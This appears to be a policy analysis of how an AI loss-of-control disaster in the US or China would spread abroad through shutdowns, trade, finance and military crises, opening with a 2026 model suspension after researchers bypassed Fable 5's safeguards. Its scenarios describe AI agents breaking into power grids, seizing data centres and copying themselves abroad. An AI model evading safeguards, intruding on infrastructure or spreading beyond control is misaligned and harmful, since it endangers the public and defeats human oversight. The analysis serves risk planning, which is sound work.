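In June 2026, a government order cut off foreign users' access to AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners working on cyberdefence.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that, by several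 accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to end access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026).

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the researchers' method in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nearly 19 days after the order.

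Some American users regained access sooner. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. A government would probably also restore services at home first after a real disaster.

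The withdrawal alarmed European companies. *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) says that a foreign government had shown it could cut off AI systems that companies had built into their daily operations, without warning or appeal. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers. The European game developers' federation, EGDF, complained that studios had suddenly lost tools for prototyping, translation and testing.

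The economic damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which gave few customers time to become dependent on it. Anthropic's older models still worked, so a game studio, for example, could go back to the one it had used the week before.

The episode is more useful as evidence of how easily a government might act. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In this case, a reported way around one model's safeguards was enough for the government to issue an order that took effect immediately.

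Keeping data in Europe would not prevent a cutoff. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that an American company could switch off its services even if they ran on computers in France. The council considers a large or long cutoff of ordinary cloud and office software unlikely. That seems right for a political dispute, but less so if American officials thought an AI system was hiding in the cloud.

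### What a three-week shutdown might cost abroad

*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that an emergency AI shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world. The loss of output in other countries would depend on whether only data centres in the United States closed or American companies had to stop their services everywhere.

In the milder case, American companies' data centres in Frankfurt and Dublin keep running. If other countries' output fell by 1 percent during a three-week shutdown, about the same rate of loss as American companies had in the Amazon failure, they would lose 0.06 percent of a year's output.

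A worldwide stop would be much worse. American companies have roughly 70 percent of Europe's cloud market, and other providers don't have the spare capacity to replace them in three weeks. Factories can't easily go back to paper records either. After a cyberattack in 2025, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems to contain the damage and built no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British group that rates such incidents, estimated the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion.

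| What stops for three weeks | Assumed loss of foreign output in those weeks | Loss over the year | Spillover rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in the United States | 1% | 0.06% | about 0.006 |
| American cloud and AI services worldwide | 5–10% | 0.3–0.6% | 0.03–0.06 |

The 5 to 10 percent figure is a guess. It takes into account that farms, building sites and most restaurants can work without the cloud for a while, and that China uses few American services. These losses would partly overlap with trade losses, because a factory that has already stopped for lack of parts loses nothing more when its software fails.

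A shutdown in China would disrupt other countries much less. Chinese cloud companies have few customers outside Asia, and many foreign users of Chinese AI models run them on their own machines, where the Chinese government can't switch them off. The spillover rate would probably be below 0.01.

### Would other governments restrict AI at home?

A British Labour MP has proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). The government rejected the idea in September 2026, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*, 2026). It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they were still available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, citing the BBC).

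A disaster can lead a government to reverse its policy within days. In autumn 2010, Germany extended the working lives of its 17 nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. Within a week of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government ordered the oldest reactors to close, and eight of the 17 never ran again. In June, parliament voted to close the others by 2022.

Germany's reactors differed in design from Fukushima's, and the country had no comparable tsunami risk. Its own reactor safety commission reported in May that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures. The United States, by contrast, had 23 reactors of the same basic type as those that failed, and it ordered safety improvements without closing them.

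Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, got less than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, and had coal plants to fall back on. France got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors and kept them running.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's nuclear closures cost about $12 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of the country's output. Their published 2022 version lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Coal plants replaced much of the lost power, and most of the cost was early deaths from air pollution, so a spillover rate would miss most of this harm.

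Major aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after its second crash. The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157. China grounded its MAX aircraft on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. Every MAX had the same flight-control software, and flight data suggested that the two crashes had begun in a similar way. Airlines could manage without the 387 grounded planes, which made up less than 2 percent of the world's fleet.

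Much of the cost of grounding the 737 MAX fell on Boeing, which estimated in January 2020 that its own costs would exceed $18 billion. Restrictions abroad would similarly hurt American AI companies, which would lose foreign customers as well as stock market value.

If an AI model failed in the United States, a foreign bank using the same model would be in the position of an airline flying the Boeing 737 MAX after its crashes. The bank's regulator would find it hard to let it keep using the model. A bank using a French model could argue that the failure didn't concern it, but this would be convincing only if someone could explain what had gone wrong. Investigators traced the MAX crashes to software that relied on a single sensor. An AI system's behaviour may have no such simple explanation, in which case a regulator couldn't tell which other models were safe.

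Other countries might keep their restrictions even after a good explanation of what went wrong. The United States cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again after 20 months, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, German voters had little interest in how their reactors differed from Japanese ones. But the more a country's hospitals and power companies depended on AI, the more likely it would be to keep using it, as France kept running its reactors after Fukushima.

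Suppose AI raises a country's output by 1 percent. If the government suspends half of AI's uses for a year, the country loses 0.5 percent of its output. If countries that produce half of the output outside the country of origin did this, the average foreign loss would be 0.25 percent, a spillover rate of 0.025. The loss would be larger in later years if AI contributed more to output.

### When a restriction prevents a second disaster

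Some of this money would be well spent, because a restriction might prevent a second disaster. If the restriction costs 0.5 percent of a year's output and a disaster would cost 10 percent, the restriction pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a disaster by more than 5 percentage points. A government that had just seen a great power lose control of its AI systems could reasonably believe that the restriction lowers the chance by that much.

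The MAX shows that waiting can be deadly. After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. If regulators had grounded it then, 157 people would not have died in the second crash, in Ethiopia. The German reactor closures look much harder to justify. Jarvis and colleagues found in their working paper that even the largest estimates of the savings on accidents and nuclear waste were far below the cost of the closures. Regulators had evidence of a particular defect in the MAX, but no similar evidence about German reactors.

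In the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, uncertainty about further attacks made players favour preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the value of AI depends on how much benefit remains after losses from accidents and their knock-on effects. By that measure, a country that kept all its AI running to avoid a small loss could end up much worse off if it then had a disaster of its own.

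The British objection still matters for some kinds of disaster. If an AI system could break into computers from abroad, as the agents did in 2026, a ban in one country would give little protection while other countries kept running the same models. A shutdown in the country of origin could help other countries more than it harmed them, even if they lost their cloud services for weeks. But if the danger was that AI would fail while running a country's power grid, that country could make itself safer by removing AI from the grid, whatever other governments did.

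## How could the disaster lead to a military crisis?

Switching off AI at home would not protect a country from a war that the disaster set off. Such a war would do far more harm than the loss of a cloud service, though it is much less likely. It could start in at least five ways: someone mistakes the AI system for an enemy, nuclear warning systems fail, a rival sees a chance to attack, a frightened government strikes to stop the system from spreading, or the country of origin loses control of its own nuclear weapons.

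### Mistaking an AI system for an enemy

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the computers that control the power grid in the American Midwest, and weeks later the power fails across the region. Engineers find that there was an intruder but don't realize it was an AI agent. Chinese hackers have broken into American utilities before, so intelligence officials tell the president that China is the most likely culprit. The president orders a cyberattack on Chinese power stations. China's leaders think this is the start of a war and put their forces on alert.

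This is misattribution, which means blaming a state for something its government did not order. If the agent broke into a Chinese missile factory, Beijing might likewise assume American spies had sent it. An American denial would prove little, because Washington would deny a real operation too.

In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, and some American officials suspected the Iraqi government. Within about a month, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. The intruders had done little damage, so nobody needed to respond before the investigators had finished. A president facing a national blackout would be under much more pressure to respond before the cause was known.

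The Hugging Face intrusion took only 12 days to explain because OpenAI came forward. An intelligence agency that found an equally skilled intruder in a missile factory would probably suspect a foreign government rather than an AI laboratory.

The scenarios collected by Stix and colleagues include two stories of how an AI disaster could lead to a military crisis, both by the RAND researchers Kalra and Boudreaux. They are illustrations rather than forecasts. In one, an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that jam signals, and China responds quickly. In the other, AI systems seize control of power grids, and China accuses the United States of unleashing them and threatens to intervene. That accusation would be hard to answer because it would be partly true.

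### The Chinese ship

An AI error has already brought American forces close to a confrontation with China. During the war with Iran in 2026, they prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report claimed that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed this in September, citing four people familiar with the episode. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how it happened:

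1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel got ready to board.

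Officials called off the operation after they examined the underlying intelligence more closely and found the chatbot's mistake. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

That may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious but took no military action. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if someone had opened fire, but it would not have made war inevitable.

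The chatbot only answered questions and people made every decision, so the episode was not a loss of control. It is evidence about the later steps in a misattribution, when an error becomes an official report and then an order. The report looked reliable partly because it had the usual format. Officials needed access to the original intelligence and enough time to read it to find the mistake, and both would be scarcer during a national blackout. Schuler reports that CNN also found that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information that AI produces.

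### When warning systems fail

Nuclear powers use satellites and radar to detect missiles early enough to respond. If a disaster cut the power or data links to some of these systems, commanders could not immediately rule out an attack, because an enemy planning a nuclear strike might begin by disabling the warning system. As a precaution, the commanders might send up bombers or move missile launchers out of their bases. The other side would see this and raise its own alert, and both would have less time to correct a mistake.

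American commanders faced such a gap on 24 November 1961. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, lost contact with the air defence headquarters and with the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It ordered bomber crews to prepare for take-off. Then the crew of a bomber flying near Thule reported that the base was still there. The supposedly separate communication lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

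A warning system can also report missiles that do not exist. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors.

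Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar then showed no missiles. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

It is unclear how close this came to a nuclear launch. Petrov could not order one himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. The false alarm still shows the value of a second warning source that does not fail for the same reason as the first. An AI disaster could disable several sources at once, as the overheated motor did in 1961. But nuclear forces have their own generators and partly separate networks, so a civilian blackout would probably leave most of their warning systems working.

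When one country puts its forces on alert, its rivals don't have to do the same. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on a higher alert. Vladimir Putin called the White House, and when Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told him about the alert, he said Russia was calling off its own military exercises. The call worked because Putin already knew from television why the Americans were alarmed. In an AI disaster, both sides might go days without knowing the cause.

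### A rival that sees a chance

If the disaster happened in the United States, US warships might be short of fuel and spare parts, and the president might need troops at home to keep order. China's leaders could conclude that the United States could not defend Taiwan this year but would recover by next year, and decide to blockade the island. The president might then order submarines unaffected by the disaster to attack the blockading ships, partly to show that the United States could still fight.

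Some governments have attacked a neighbour in turmoil. Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977, three years after a revolution there, and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, after Iran's new rulers had purged thousands of officers. Both attackers overestimated how weak their victims were. The Soviet Union and Cuba helped Ethiopia drive the Somalis out within a year, and the Iran-Iraq war lasted eight years and barely moved the border.

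As Ethiopia shows, a regional war can draw in a great power. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break this risk into factors that multiply:

risk of great-power war = rate of regional wars × chance that great powers join on opposite sides × chance that this creates pressure to escalate × chance that attempts to calm it fail

If a disaster doubled both the rate of regional wars and the chance that attempts to calm them failed, the risk would quadruple. Kempkey and colleagues do not quantify these factors. They judge it "somewhat likely" that regional wars which draw in rival great powers make a great-power war more likely, but stress that they are claiming only the direction of the effect, not its size.

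By one count, no regional war during the Cold War grew into a great-power war. The explanation given is partly that leaders could communicate directly and had hours to decide, and an AI disaster would put both at risk. The count is disputable because Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea for almost three years, though that war did not spread beyond Korea.

### Do disasters make wars more likely?

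Political scientists, including Travis Nelson in *When Disaster Strikes* (2010), have compared records of natural disasters with records of conflicts between states. In *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* (2022), Lee, Mitchell and colleagues studied pairs of rival states between 1900 and 2010 and found that disasters made new rivalries more likely and existing ones longer. Rivals with more disasters also had more military disputes. Slow disasters such as droughts were more strongly linked to conflict than sudden ones such as earthquakes, and an AI disaster would be more like the sudden ones.

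*Avalanches and Olive Branches* (Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski, 2011) found that disasters can help rivals make peace. Greece and Turkey, the usual example, sent each other rescue teams after earthquakes in August and September 1999, and their relations improved greatly. Their foreign ministers had begun talks before the first earthquake, so the disasters probably sped up a change that was already under way.

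This research can't be used to estimate the chance of war after an AI disaster. A "military dispute" in these data can be a threat or a show of force in which nobody dies. The disasters studied were also small relative to a great power's economy, and an earthquake does not look like an enemy attack. The closest precedent for a collapse in a nuclear great power is the Soviet Union around 1991, and no foreign country invaded it.

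### Striking to stop the system from spreading

Suppose an AI system has taken over several data centres in western China, and Chinese engineers need another week to shut it down. American officials fear that it will copy itself abroad before then. They try to disable the data centres with a cyberattack, and when that fails, the president orders a missile strike. China's commanders see missiles coming and cannot tell what warheads they carry or where they will land.

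In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of such attacks to prevent a disaster. They argue that any state racing to build an AI vastly better than humans endangers its rivals, because the state could use the AI to dominate them or could lose control of it, in which case the AI could destroy them. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has less reason to start.

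Hendrycks and colleagues call this threat of mutual sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that the AI superpowers are already in this position. Sabotage would begin with spying and hidden tampering, such as corrupting an AI's training data. If this failed, a state could openly attack data centres or their power plants, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Burying a large data centre to protect it would add years to construction, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

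Critics' main objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. AI development is gradual and takes place inside data centres that may also serve ordinary customers, so a dangerous project is harder to recognise than a nuclear strike. A state could sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one, and the victim could mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing that states make clear in advance how they would respond, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections. AI systems might carry out some inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, to avoid leaking secrets. These measures would make mistakes less likely, provided that rivals agreed to let each other in.

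Once a government has lost control of an AI system, threatening to sabotage it no longer helps, because the government would already be trying to stop it. The sabotage itself might still help, and China might even welcome it. A rival that had spent years learning how to disable Chinese data centres could offer to help China do so. Hendrycks and colleagues mention off-switches that several states would control jointly, which would be a more orderly way to arrange such help. If China had not agreed to it, the same cyberattack would look like an attempt to exploit the disaster.

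A rival's incentive to strike would depend on how bad the loss of control was. If the AI system could kill everyone, bombing a data centre might be worth the risk of war. If the loss of control was limited and didn't threaten other countries' survival, waiting would almost always be wiser. But foreign officials might not know in the first week which situation they were facing.

Other states might also worry about what the country of origin would do after it recovered. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states that expect superintelligence to undermine their nuclear deterrent have a reason to attack the data centres and chip plants of a rival that is building it. They would have to attack before it was finished, and might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. A disaster could make an attack more tempting by revealing how advanced the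 rival's AI was while the rival's defences were weak.

Dangerous programmes have sometimes been sabotaged or bombed. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed state to contain an accident. When the Chernobyl reactor spread radioactive material across Europe in 1986, foreign doctors and equipment went to the Soviet Union. Bombing would only have made that accident worse, but destroying a data centre might stop an AI system that had no copies elsewhere.

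### Losing control of nuclear weapons

A disaster could also cut a country's leaders off from their nuclear forces. Generals and political rivals might then each claim to be in charge. Soldiers who had gone unpaid for weeks might stop guarding warheads. Other nuclear powers would then worry about theft or an unauthorised launch, and might raise their alert levels or even consider seizing the weapons.

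The Soviet Union came close to the first part of this in August 1991, when senior officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev while he was on holiday in Crimea. They cut his telephone lines, and for about three days he could not use the briefcase that linked him to the nuclear command system. The defence minister, who had a similar briefcase, was one of the plotters. The coup failed, and no weapons went missing.

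When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, more than 3,000 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In Russia, inflation was wiping out most of the value of guards' and scientists' pay. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a research institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts. His employer did not notice, and the police caught him by chance.

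The US Congress had already agreed to help in November 1991, when Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded it to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. A similar plan had failed weeks earlier, partly because many members did not want to give money to an old enemy. The $400 million was little more than 0.1 percent of the yearly US defence budget. Over the next two decades the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads, and by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no warheads left.

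The American programme to secure former Soviet weapons is the best evidence that a country may help to secure a former rival's weapons out of self-interest. But the rivalry had largely ended by then, and the new governments wanted American money. Russia ended most of the cooperation between 2012 and 2014, as relations worsened. China and the United States are very unlikely to let each other's engineers near their warheads during an AI disaster. They would more easily accept advice, money or equipment that did not require access to the weapons.

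A government losing control of its nuclear weapons is probably the least likely of the five ways a crisis could begin. A country that lost 10 percent of its output would still have a government, unlike the Soviet Union, which ceased to exist. China has traditionally kept most of its roughly 600 warheads apart from their missiles, which makes an unauthorised launch harder. The United States keeps hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes, but their crews need valid codes to launch them.

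### What would a war cost?

The best-known estimates are for a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics, the news company's research group, estimated that such a war would cost about $10 trillion in its first year:

| Economy | Loss of output in the first year |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% |
| South Korea | 23.3% |
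| China | 16.7% |
| Japan | 13.5% |
| United States | 6.7% |
| World | 10.2% |

Its February 2026 update puts the cost at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of world output. China's loss is lower than in the earlier estimate, at 11 percent, while the American loss is almost unchanged at 6.6 percent. The European Union would lose 10.9 percent even if it stayed out of the fighting.

Stix and colleagues put the cost of a conflict triggered by an AI system at $1 trillion to $10 trillion, with a midpoint of $5.5 trillion. The upper end is Bloomberg's 2024 estimate for a war over Taiwan. The lower end comes from a 2022 study of a blockade of Taiwan by the research firm Rhodium Group, so the midpoint is not an estimate for either scenario. Stix and colleagues note that both sources count only the disruption of trade, not the direct costs of fighting. The range also excludes nuclear war, which could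 kill hundreds of millions of people.

By Bloomberg's figures, a war would cost other countries about 10 percent of a year's output. Each percentage point that the disaster added to the chance of war would add 0.1 percent to their expected loss, or 0.01 to the spillover rate. The chance would have to rise by 10 to 30 points for the expected loss from war to match the losses through trade. An increase of 1 to 5 points seems more plausible, which would add 0.01 to 0.05 to the spillover rate. This is a guess, and it is an average, so the actual loss from war would be far larger if one broke out and zero if not. Some of the war losses would also overlap with the trade losses, because a war can't stop trade that the disaster has already stopped.

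### The US-China channel for AI incidents

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. The two militaries are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The leaders did not conclude a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*.

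US and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue as part of trade talks shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They planned another exchange for November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of the AI incident channel as a plan.

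A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

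Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on basic limits for AI safety. Such an agreement would be important, but a short item on a financial website is weak evidence for it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

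If the channel works, it would help with some kinds of crisis much more than others:

| How the crisis begins | What the channel could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone mistakes the AI system for an enemy | Tell the other government whose system it is and that nobody ordered the attack | A real attacker would send the same message |
| Warning systems fail | Explain the failure before an alert spreads | The message may reach the military too late |
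| A rival sees a chance to attack | Very little | A warning could reveal how weak the country is |
| Others want to strike to stop the system | Report on progress in containing it, or ask for help | The rival may not believe the report |
| Leaders lose control of nuclear weapons | Reassure others about who is in charge | The people on the line may not know |

The channel would be most useful against misattribution, if the other side believed the message. Computer logs that foreign experts could check would help, and so would a record of honest warnings about minor incidents. A government that had received accurate warnings about small intrusions would have some reason to trust the next warning. Incidents involving OpenAI's agents gave the US government several occasions to issue such warnings in 2026, though the victims were in friendly countries.

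A hotline between governments helps only if someone answers it. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials did not respond to the US ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The telephones worked in both cases, but they might not in an AI disaster, so the hotline would need its own power supply and a connection that did not depend on either country's public networks.

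## How would the total loss be divided, and could countries protect themselves?

If the disaster did not lead to war, most of the harm abroad would come through trade, finance and shutdowns. The external share is the part of the world's total loss that falls outside the country of origin. It depends on that country's size and the spillover rate.

### A formula for the external share

Let *s* be the country of origin's share of world output, *e* the spillover rate, and *d* the percentage fall in the country's own output. The country of origin loses *s* × *d* percent of world output. The other countries produce the remaining 1 − *s* and lose *e* × *d* percent of it. Dividing the loss abroad by the total gives:

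external share = *e*(1 − *s*) / [*s* + *e*(1 − *s*)]

The size of the fall, *d*, cancels out, so a small disaster and a large one have the same external share as long as the spillover rate stays the same. That rate would change if critical parts ran out.

China produces about 17 percent of world output, so a 10 percent fall in its output reduces world output by 1.7 percent. With an assumed spillover rate of 0.2, other countries lose 2 percent of their own output. They produce 83 percent of world output, so their loss equals 1.66 percent of the world total. About half of the total loss therefore falls outside China, but the average foreign economy loses only a fifth as large a share of its output as China does.

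The table repeats the calculation for other assumed spillover rates. The output shares, 16.8 percent for China and 25.5 percent for the United States, come from IMF forecasts for 2026 in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

| Spillover rate | Average loss abroad from a 10% fall | External share, disaster in China | External share, disaster in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 20% | 13% |
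| 0.1 | 1% | 33% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 50% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 60% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 71% | 59% |

At any given rate, a smaller share of the loss falls abroad when the disaster is in the United States than when it is in China, because the United States makes up more of the world economy. Half of the loss falls abroad at a rate of 0.2 for China and 0.34 for the United States.

### Which spillover rate is realistic?

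Abdel-Latif and Popescu (2025), in *Spillovers from Large Emerging Economies*, estimated rates for both countries with one model, using data on 63 economies from 2001 to 2023. They distinguished demand shocks, in which people buy less, from supply shocks, in which goods are scarce. An AI disaster would be both. After one year, the spillover rates were:

| Shock | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
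|---|---|---|
| China, demand | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| China, supply | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| US, demand | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| US, supply | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Weighted by the size of each economy, these average between 0.2 and 0.3 for both countries. Abdel-Latif and Popescu got a much higher figure for China, about 0.75, when they measured how other economies usually move after a surprise in Chinese growth, whatever kind of shock caused it. The World Bank's rates of 0.6 to 0.8 for the United States may be high for a similar reason.

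Most earlier studies found that a 1 percent fall in Chinese output lowers world output by 0.2 to 0.5 percent. Excluding China's own loss, output in the rest of the world falls by only 0.04 to 0.4 percent.

In the same model, the Chinese rates rise over time, to between 0.4 and 0.8 after three years. The spillover rate is much lower in a long-run trade model described by Abdel-Latif, Fernandez-Arias and colleagues (2024). In that model, output falls by about 10 percent in all ten large emerging economies of the G20, including China, but by only 0.15 percent in the rest of the world. That is a spillover rate of 0.015, and China accounts for about half of it.

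The long-run model compares the world before the shock with the world after everyone has adapted to it, when a Polish factory has found another source of motors and rival producers have expanded. It leaves out financial panic. The model is a reasonable picture of a decade in which China never recovers, but it is of little use for estimating losses in the first year, when most of the damage in the reference cases occurs.

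The rates for each channel of spillover can also be added up. All of these are rough working ranges, and several rest on guesses:

| Channel | Disaster in the US | Disaster in China |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, with a small allowance for missing parts | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Financial markets | 0.1–0.3 | 0.05–0.1 |
| Shutdown of computing | 0.01–0.06 | below 0.01 |
| New restrictions on AI abroad | about 0.025 | about 0.025 |
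| Simple sum | 0.24–0.69 | 0.18–0.44 |

Simply adding the channels together gives too high a figure because they overlap. Allowing for this, 0.4 seems a fair central estimate for the United States, with a defensible range of 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.25 for China, with a defensible range of 0.15 to 0.4. These estimates and ranges are judgements.

| | Disaster in the US | Disaster in China |
|---|---|---|
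| Loss in the country of origin | $3.3 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| Loss in all other countries | $3.8 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| Average loss abroad | 4% | 2.5% |
| External share | 54% | 55% |
| External share over the defensible range | 37–64% | 43–66% |

The two external shares are almost equal by coincidence. The United States has a larger economy, which lowers its external share, but the dollar and American stocks give it a higher spillover rate.

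The loss from war should be estimated separately, because war would either happen or not. If war cost other countries 10 percent of their output, as in the estimates for Taiwan, it would need a 20 percent chance of happening for its expected loss to match a 2 percent economic loss. A government preparing for the disaster should treat war as a small chance of a very large loss rather than as a slightly worse recession.

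### Who would lose more than the average?

Distance from China matters less than what a country sells. If Chinese output fell by 10 percent, the regional rates in Abdel-Latif and Popescu imply that a typical affected country in Asia or the Americas would lose 3 to 3.6 percent of its output. In Europe it would lose 2.6 percent after a demand shock but only 0.7 percent after a supply shock, because Europe has mainly been a seller to China. These figures are somewhat high because they leave out countries with no clear effect. The estimate for Europe may still be too low for a disaster that stopped the supply of parts, because the model is based on much milder disruptions.

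Estimates for China's poorer neighbours are lower. Business Insider reports a World Bank finding that a 1 percent slowdown in China could reduce growth in neighbouring developing economies by up to 0.21 percent.

**Commodity exporters** would do worse than most. Saudi Arabia's rate is about 0.55, so a 10 percent fall in Chinese output would reduce its output by about 5.5 percent. The same model implies that the oil price would fall by 16 to 22 percent after a year, from $96 a barrel to about $75 to $81.

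**Chip exporters** would be among the worst hit if the disaster happened in the United States. Trade in AI-related goods rose by 67 percent in the first half of 2026 (Feng 2026, *Betting on explosive AI growth, WTO chief economist explains tariffs' limited impact*). These goods made up less than 15 percent of world goods trade but 47 percent of its growth. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026* finds that the export gains were concentrated in a few economies.

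South Korea shows how strong the effect can be. Axios reports that its economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5 percent in the first quarter, when the IMF had expected 1.8 percent. An abrupt end to American orders would reverse much of that growth, whereas most countries in Africa or Latin America have no comparable gain to lose.

**Indebted poor countries** would have trouble paying for imports. In a made-up example, a government spends 20 percent of its revenue on dollar debt, and the panic makes a dollar cost 25 percent more in its own currency. Debt payments then take 25 percent of revenue, and the government has to cut all other spending by about 6 percent. Its tax revenue would probably be falling at the same time.

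The Iran war had a similar pattern. In April 2026 the IMF cut its growth forecast for 2026 and 2027 combined by 0.5 points for low-income countries that import energy, but by only 0.2 points for advanced economies that import it. Poor countries also get less outside help than they used to. Official aid fell by 9 percent in 2024, and in October 2025 the IMF (2025) expected a similar fall that year. Losses stated as a percentage of output also don't show how much people suffer. A family that already spends most of its income on food would suffer far more from a 4 percent loss than a family in Denmark would.

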